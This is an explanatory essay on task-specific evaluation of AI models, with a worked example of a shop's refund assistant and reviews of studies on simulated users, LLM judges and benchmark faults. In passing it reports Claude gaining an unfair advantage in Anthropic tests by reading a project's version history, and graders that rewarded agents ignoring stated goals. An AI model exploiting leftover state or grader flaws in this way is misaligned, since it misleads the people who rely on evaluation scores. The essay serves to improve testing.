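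Simulated patients did not reproduce the human results, though they seem a more promising test because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers gave a language model each scenario and told it to act as the patient and ask one of the three models for advice. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. They also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. How hard a scenario was for them was only weakly related to how often people chose a wrong action in it, and unrelated to how often people failed to name a condition.

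Participants in the trial read about symptoms instead of having them, so they couldn't notice anything the text left out, and they had less reason to be careful than someone in pain. These limits also affected the control group, so they cast more doubt on the absolute percentages than on the comparison between groups.

### Newer models and better-informed users

The trial's conversations date from August to October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students that had the opposite result. Students who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, and none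 of the others did.

This evidence is as direct as the evidence from the public, since both trials assigned people at random and measured what they concluded. The students' training may explain the difference, because they knew which findings to pass on and could judge a list of suggested diseases. But the two trials also used different cases and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. A model may help a shop's returns staff but confuse its customers, or the reverse, so a test with one group is weak evidence about the other.

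Developers have built several newer medical tools to fix the communication problem, but tested them without patients. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that guides the conversation with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, so the user doesn't have to know which symptoms matter. The system followed the charts correctly in 99.1% of 37,200 tests with simulated conversations. For *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.2 to run a triage tool, play its patients and judge the results, although people also rated conversations from 40 cases. Both designs could well work better than a plain chatbot, but the 2024 trial gives good reason not to assume so until patients have tried them.

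More accurate and consistent models should remove some of the errors in the transcripts, such as the opposite advice about the headache. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and consistent of three models on questions about breathing problems. All three still missed some urgent cases, and the study did not involve users, so it does not conclude that unsupervised use is safe.

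### Simulated customers

Benchmarks for shop assistants depend heavily on simulated users, because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

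The simulated customers were too helpful to be realistic. Real customers sent short messages 29% of the time, but GPT-4o playing a customer did so only 1% of the time, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a real person might write only that she needs help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers often tried another approach instead of complaining. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their data, some habits improved and others got worse, and its overall realism score fell.

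People also disagreed with the automatic grader. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Either can be wrong, because a customer who can't see the shop's database may be happy with a refund that breaks the policy, while a database check won't show that a customer left thinking she had been refused.

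Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that even the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer, and the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Another agent tested with a different simulator could therefore score about nine points higher or lower for that reason alone.

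Seshadri and colleagues also chose 18 of the tasks so that the agent's success with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but the success rates with simulated customers were too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

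The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Testing with a single simulated customer who writes in one style can't detect such a gap.

Simulated customers are still useful for quickly comparing versions of an assistant, which requires many identical conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For the shop, a few dozen conversations with patient staff playing customers wouldn't be enough. The testers should resemble the people who write in, and shouldn't know what information the assistant needs.

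### Developers who use AI

Human trials also go out of date. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on only some of the tasks. According to METR's abstract, which Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This was surprising because coding scores were rising fast at the time.

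*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a new experiment that METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Among developers from the original trial, METR estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

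Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the experiment, because they didn't want to work without AI. This removed the tasks on which AI helped most. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

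The early result is therefore a poor guide to coding with AI today, but it still shows how a benchmark score can fail to predict whether a tool helps its users. The developers spent time writing instructions, waiting for output, and checking and correcting it, and a benchmark that only runs the finished code doesn't measure that time.

### When a test without users is enough

Some jobs have no user to simulate. Suppose the shop also wants a system that reads suppliers' invoices overnight and enters the amounts in its accounts. Each invoice is complete before the system starts, nobody is there to answer questions, and the result is a line in a database. Running the system on last month's invoices therefore reproduces the conditions of use almost exactly.

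Stored inputs can also be a fair test of one stage in a longer job. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a telephone triage system that starts from a short written note about the caller and works through the guidelines that nurses use. The system chose the right level of care for 95% of notes, compared with 47% for a language model without the guidelines. Stored notes test this stage fairly if they resemble the ones staff write. They don't test how well the system could question a frightened caller, or whether the caller would follow its advice.

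Repeated runs matter more when no person is there to notice a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but isn't acceptable working on its own. The owner can skip the test customers for her invoice system, but she should run each invoice several times and have staff check any whose amount changes between runs.

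## A task-specific eval worked through with numbers

The owner can now replace the four premises with measurements. She runs the assistant in the configuration she will deploy, on requests from her own records, checks what happened to the money, and runs each case more than once. The shop's figures below are invented, but the methods come from published work on evaluation.

The test uses the same model version, prompt, policy search, tools and step limit as the live assistant. It runs on a copy of the shop's database, so test refunds don't pay out real money. The copy keeps the outdated policy documents still in the live collection. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends storing all such settings with the result, or the test dates if the provider doesn't offer a fixed model version.

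Each attempt starts from a fresh copy, because a model can gain an unfair advantage from what earlier attempts left behind. Claude did this in some of Anthropic's internal tests by reading a project's version history. When a case needs a conversation, a language model plays the customer. People who resemble the shop's customers repeat some of the cases.

### Cases from real failures

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent often have large effects, which even a small test can detect. The owner picks 40 cases from last month's complaints and staff corrections. For each case, she stores the customer's message, the order record, the policy in force that day and the correct result.

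Two staff members should independently reach the same verdict on a case. If they disagree about whether a customer may return a cracked sale item, the owner has to settle the policy before she can grade the assistant on it. She should also carry out the correct solution by hand and make sure the grader passes it. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

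The test must include some cases where the right result is no refund. If the shop tested only valid claims, the owner could raise the score by making the assistant refund everyone. Anthropic found that it needed similar cases while testing web search in its Claude app. A model that searches for everything would do well on a test made up only of questions that need a search, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

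The owner picked these 40 cases because they had gone wrong, so their pass rate doesn't measure how often the assistant succeeds with customers. They form what Anthropic calls a capability suite, a set of tasks the assistant often fails, so its score has room to rise. A regression suite contains tasks the assistant already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. As the owner fixes failures, she moves those cases into the regression suite, which shows whether a later change brings a failure back.

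A regression suite shouldn't block a release every time an attempt fails. Suppose it has 50 cases with three attempts each, and every attempt has a 99% chance of success. The chance that all 150 attempts succeed is 0.99^150, or about 22%, so a rule requiring every attempt to pass would usually block an assistant that hadn't changed. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends tracking pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking changes on single noisy runs. The owner can still be stricter about wrong payments by rerunning any case that produces one and blocking the release if it happens again.

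### How many cases, and of which kinds

To estimate the success rate with customers, the owner needs a random sample. If a share p of n randomly chosen requests pass, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 cases and 4 points with 400. Running 50 cases eight times each also gives 400 results, but if some cases always pass and the rest always fail, the repeats add no information and the margin stays at 11 points. The margin falls to 4 points only if every case has the same 80% chance of passing.

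A plain random sample contains few of the requests that can cost the shop the most money. Suspected fraud, duplicate claims and refunds above $100 make up 2% of its requests, so 400 random cases would include about eight. At a 60% pass rate, the margin of error on eight cases is about 34 percentage points. The owner therefore samples randomly within each kind of request and includes many more of the rare kinds than a plain random sample would.

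| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Test cases | Passed | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine returns and damaged goods | 80% | 200 | 180 | 1.6 |
| Policy exceptions | 18% | 100 | 80 | 0.72 |
| Suspected fraud, duplicates, refunds above $100 | 2% | 100 | 60 | 0.08 |

The assistant passes 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%, but the test has far more hard cases than the shop's inbox. Routine requests make up 80% of real requests but only 50% of the test, so each routine case gets a weight of 80/50, or 1.6. The weighted pass rate is:

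(180 × 1.6 + 80 × 0.72 + 60 × 0.08) / 400 = 87.6%

This is the estimate for real customers. Its margin is about 3.6 points, slightly wider than the 3.2 points of a plain random sample of the same size, but the margin for the rare, costly kind falls from 34 points to about 10.

Researchers in other fields use the same method. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting money laundering, keeps every illicit case and a sample of the harmless ones, then reweights the results. Up to 30% of the sampled harmless cases are ones that other models flagged as suspicious. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends a similar design for checking a live system when people can label only a few of its outputs.

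The method can go wrong if the owner includes too few routine requests. With only 20 in a test of 400, each would have a weight of 16, and one lucky pass would raise the estimate by four points. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which searches for rare failures by sampling where they are likely, limits this problem by always drawing some cases from the ordinary mix of requests.

Even 400 cases can't rule out rare failures. If the assistant makes no wrong payments in 400 random requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3/400, or about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At $60 per wrong payment, that rate would cost about $450 per 1,000 requests.

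### Checking the refund record

After each attempt, a program compares the database with the correct final state. It checks whether the right amount went to the right account for the right order, whether the ticket has the right status, and whether anything else changed. The assistant's closing message does not affect the result. The owner also scores a do-nothing assistant with the same checks.

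Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. But Mullen and Gunderman check individual steps in simple tasks with one good solution. For example, an agent fails one of their tests if it reports the weather without calling the search tool. For refunds, it shouldn't matter whether the assistant reads the policy before or after it looks up the order, but it must verify the customer's identity before it pays, because that sequence is part of the job.

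Anthropic also suggests partial credit, since an assistant that finds the order but can't issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. The owner can record these steps separately to find faults and still count only complete successes when she estimates costs. She should also read a sample of transcripts, from both passes and failures, to see whether the assistant made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

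### Correcting the score from an LLM judge

A program can't easily decide whether a reply explained the refund clearly, so the owner uses an LLM judge for that. To measure its accuracy, she has staff grade 200 random replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge passes 95% of the replies that staff consider clear and fails 60% of those they consider unclear. It passes 82% of the replies in the whole test.

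Let θ be the true share of clear replies, q₁ the judge's pass rate on clear replies and q₀ its failure rate on unclear ones. The judge's overall pass rate p includes the clear replies it passes and the unclear ones it fails to catch:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction that solves this equation for θ:

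θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the shop, that is (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 76%. As a check, if 764 of 1,000 replies are clear, the judge passes about 726 of them and about 94 of the 236 unclear ones, for a total of 820, or 82%.

The judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than about 89% of replies are clear, and too low when more are. It also understates improvements. If the true share of clear replies rises by 4 points, the judge's pass rate rises by only 0.55 × 4, or 2.2 points.

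The correction makes the estimate much less precise. The judge's 82% has a margin of error of about 4 points from the number of replies alone. The corrected 76% has a margin of about 10 points, because the staff's 200 grades only roughly estimate the judge's error rates and dividing by 0.55 magnifies all the uncertainty. The staff's grades alone would estimate the share of clear replies to within about 6 points, so for this purpose using such a weak judge is worse than using none. A judge that graded 5,000 replies and was right 95% of the time on both clear and unclear replies would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

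The correction can also mislead when the owner compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. Suppose 74% of a new model's replies are truly clear, and its unclear replies sound more convincing, so the judge fails only 45% of those. The judge then passes about 85% of all the new model's replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives about 81%, so the new model looks about five points better than the old one when it is two points worse.

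Fiedler found a reversal like this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where reusing the error rates gave a clearly negative difference between two models although the true difference was positive. To avoid this, staff must grade some replies from each model. He also tested PPI++, which starts from the staff's average grade and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rate on all replies and its pass rate on the graded ones. PPI++ worked better with weak judges.

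Judges are also inconsistent. In a test by Grynets and colleagues, one judge's verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the least random setting. In another test by the same group, answers based on identical retrieved text got average relevance scores of 0.49 and 0.41. Patel and colleagues cite a sample of 30 industrial maintenance scenarios in which agreement involving LLM judges was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

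When most replies are good, even a poor judge can have a high agreement rate. If 90% of replies are clear, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 90% of the time but never catches an unclear reply. The owner should look at q₁ and q₀ separately. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information and using a separate judge for each quality, such as empathy or clarity.

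Grynets and colleagues let judges sort and explain results, but never decide whether to accept a change. That rule suits refunds, where a program can check the main question against the database. It would be too strict for a system that writes condolence letters, because no program can check their quality and people would have to do much of the grading.

### Replacing the model

Suppose a new model comes out and the owner tests it on the same 400 cases. She runs each case three times with each model and uses the first attempts for the main comparison.

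| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 306 | 14 |
| Old model fails | 30 | 50 |

The new model fixes 30 cases and breaks 14, so the number of passes rises from 320 to 336, a gain of 4 percentage points. Only the 44 changed cases help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14, in either direction, would be about 2% (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.02).

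If the owner treated the two pass rates as coming from separate samples, p would be about 0.14, and she might dismiss the gain as chance. Comparing the models case by case removes most of the variation from some cases being harder than others. Jarmak stresses that this works only if both models face the same case in the same state, including the same version of the policy documents.

Before the test, the owner should also decide how large a gain would matter. When about 11% of 400 cases change, as here, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 4.6 points. It would probably miss a gain of 2 points, so a nonsignificant result wouldn't show that the models are equal.

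Weighting the cases by real requests hardly changes the gain, which becomes 4.1 points with a margin of about 3.7. On this evidence, the new model probably gives more customers the right result. But in five of the 14 broken cases, it refunds sale items that the policy excludes.

| Kind of request | Fixed | Broken | Wrong payments among the broken cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine returns and damaged goods | 14 | 5 | 0 |
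| Policy exceptions | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Suspected fraud, duplicates, refunds above $100 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that in all the remaining changed cases, one model handles the request correctly and the other needlessly hands it to staff, which costs $6. Over 1,000 real requests, the new model avoids about 50 handovers and saves $298. It also makes five wrong payments per 100 policy exceptions, or nine per 1,000 requests, which cost $540 at $60 each. The new model passes more cases but costs the shop about $240 more per 1,000 requests.

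If the five wrong payments had been among the rare requests, they would have represented only one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, and the new model would have been cheaper. The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these two situations applies.

Five cases are still too few to show which model is cheaper. The true rate of new wrong payments could be from about 3 to 20 per 1,000 requests, and the new model is cheaper only if the rate is below 5 per 1,000. Some of the 14 broken cases and 30 fixes may also be chance results that would disappear in a rerun. The other two attempts at each case help identify these. If the new model pays out wrongly on all three attempts at the same request, chance is an unlikely explanation.

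Next, the owner should read the five transcripts. If the new model doesn't recognise "clearance" as another word for a sale, she can add a line to the prompt or have an ordinary program check for sale items before any payment. She then needs to rerun the full test, because the change could affect other requests, and add sale-item cases she didn't use when writing the fix.

Jarmak recommends writing down the release rule before comparing models, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a preferred model. The shop's rule might be to release a new model only if the weighted pass rate does not fall, the estimated cost per 1,000 requests does not rise, and no new kind of wrong payment recurs in reruns. The new model fails this rule for now, despite its significant gain.

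An eval can also prevent a bad upgrade. In an older example from Yan, Voiceflow's intent classification test showed a 10% drop in performance when the company moved from one version of GPT-3.5 to a newer one. General benchmark scores would not have shown whether the newer version was worse at Voiceflow's task.

### Faults in the eval itself

A team can easily blame the model for faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that the results of some tasks varied by chance, so no agent could reproduce them exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because the harness changed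 too, we can't tell how much of the 53-point rise came from fixing the grader.

Faults can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic reports that METR found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. The grader therefore failed models that followed the instructions and could pass models that ignored the stated goal.

Grynets and colleagues had similar trouble with their migration test when a network outage was recorded as 109 failed translations. They now record such cases as inconclusive. They recommend looking for an outage first, then for a fault in the test, then checking that a do-nothing system scores worse by more than the noise, and only then looking for a fault in the system. The shop should do the same if its assistant suddenly fails 50 cases, since the payment service in the test environment may be down.

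Even with a sound grader, the score becomes too high if the owner uses it to tune the assistant. If she tries 20 prompts on the same 400 cases and keeps the best, its score will be inflated partly by luck (the winner's curse) and partly by any wording that happens to suit those cases. Patel and colleagues report that in the planning track of the CODS competition, scores on hidden scenarios averaged 11.3 points below those on public ones. Part of that drop may be due to luck in choosing each team's best entry, or to the hidden scenarios being harder. The owner can guard against this inflation by setting aside perhaps 100 cases and using them only for the final decision.

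The sample may also be unrepresentative from the start. Last month's records don't include customers who gave up before writing, and they contain few questions about a product that goes on sale next week. If the shop sampled only the old assistant's successful conversations, it would leave out the requests that assistant handled worst. Sampling from all incoming messages, including those that staff took over, avoids this last problem.

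Cases go out of date when the returns policy changes or customers start asking about new products. Jarmak recommends adding cases when live failures reveal a gap in the set, and removing those that no longer match the job. If the owner changes many cases at once, she should run the current assistant on both the old and the new set, or she won't know whether a lower score is due to a worse assistant or harder cases.

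A test can also be too easy or too narrow to show progress. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed with Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt and did not capture improvements on longer, more complex tasks. A shop that tests only one-message requests might reject a model that is much better at long disputes.

### Monitoring and A/B tests

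Some of these faults appear only after release. Live monitoring can show that customers have begun to ask about a recalled toaster, that the policy search has slowed down, or that the assistant hands over twice as many requests as last month. But it detects problems only after they reach customers, and live requests don't come with correct answers to check the assistant's replies against.

Complaints give a particularly distorted picture of refund errors, because customers who get too little money will often write back, but few will report getting too much. The shop should therefore have a program compare each day's refunds with the orders and the policy, and have staff review a random sample of conversations. Jarmak warns against reviewing only the conversations that an automatic check has flagged, because that leaves out the errors the check misses.

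An A/B test assigns customers at random to two versions of the assistant and compares the results. It can measure things that stored cases can't, such as how many customers phone the shop because they misunderstood a reply. Grynets and colleagues would accept or reject a change based only on tests on fixed data, and would use live records to detect drift and find new test cases. That is sensible for ordinary monitoring, where a fall in complaints could have many causes, but less convincing for a randomised test, which has a proper comparison group.

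An A/B test is slow and risks real errors. Suppose the old model makes 10 wrong payments per 1,000 requests and the new one makes 19. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 2,800 requests for each model. At 200 requests a day, split between the two models, that takes four weeks, and the new model would make about 25 extra wrong payments, totaling $1,500. It makes more sense to look for such errors on a copy of the database first and use the A/B test for questions that only real customers can answer.

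### When a benchmark and a short trial are enough

An eval can cost more than it's worth. If preparing and checking a case takes 15 minutes, 400 cases take 100 hours of staff time, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. Suppose an engineer's work on the test database and grader adds $5,000. Running three attempts per case with two models at 10 cents each adds only $240. An LLM judge can cost more than the work it grades. In one of Grynets and colleagues' experiments, the judge cost about $3 and the work about $1.20.

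In the example above, choosing the right model saves about $240 per 1,000 requests. A shop with 6,000 requests a month would recover the $8,000 in less than six months. A shop with 100 requests a month would save only $24 a month, so it would need almost 28 years.

The smaller shop can still use the 40 cases from real failures, which take about ten hours to prepare. Anthropic advises building such a set early, while Mullen and Gunderman advise against evals until an agent can handle routine work. In practice the difference is small, because Anthropic also says teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition. If an assistant can't yet issue a simple refund, the team can see that it needs repair without running 400 cases.

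For some jobs, even 40 cases would be unnecessary. If a shop wants a model to draft product descriptions that an employee edits before publication, errors are easy to see and do little harm. The owner can choose two or three inexpensive models that do well on a public benchmark, have staff try each for a week, and keep the one whose drafts need the least editing. The same approach works for a one-off job, such as sorting 300 old emails, because checking the results by hand takes no longer than building a test.

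A small shop can also use a short trial for refunds if an employee approves every payment. Fifty requests would give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the employee would catch most wrong payments before they went out. If the shop later wants to let the assistant pay without approval, it can use the approved and corrected refunds as its first test cases.
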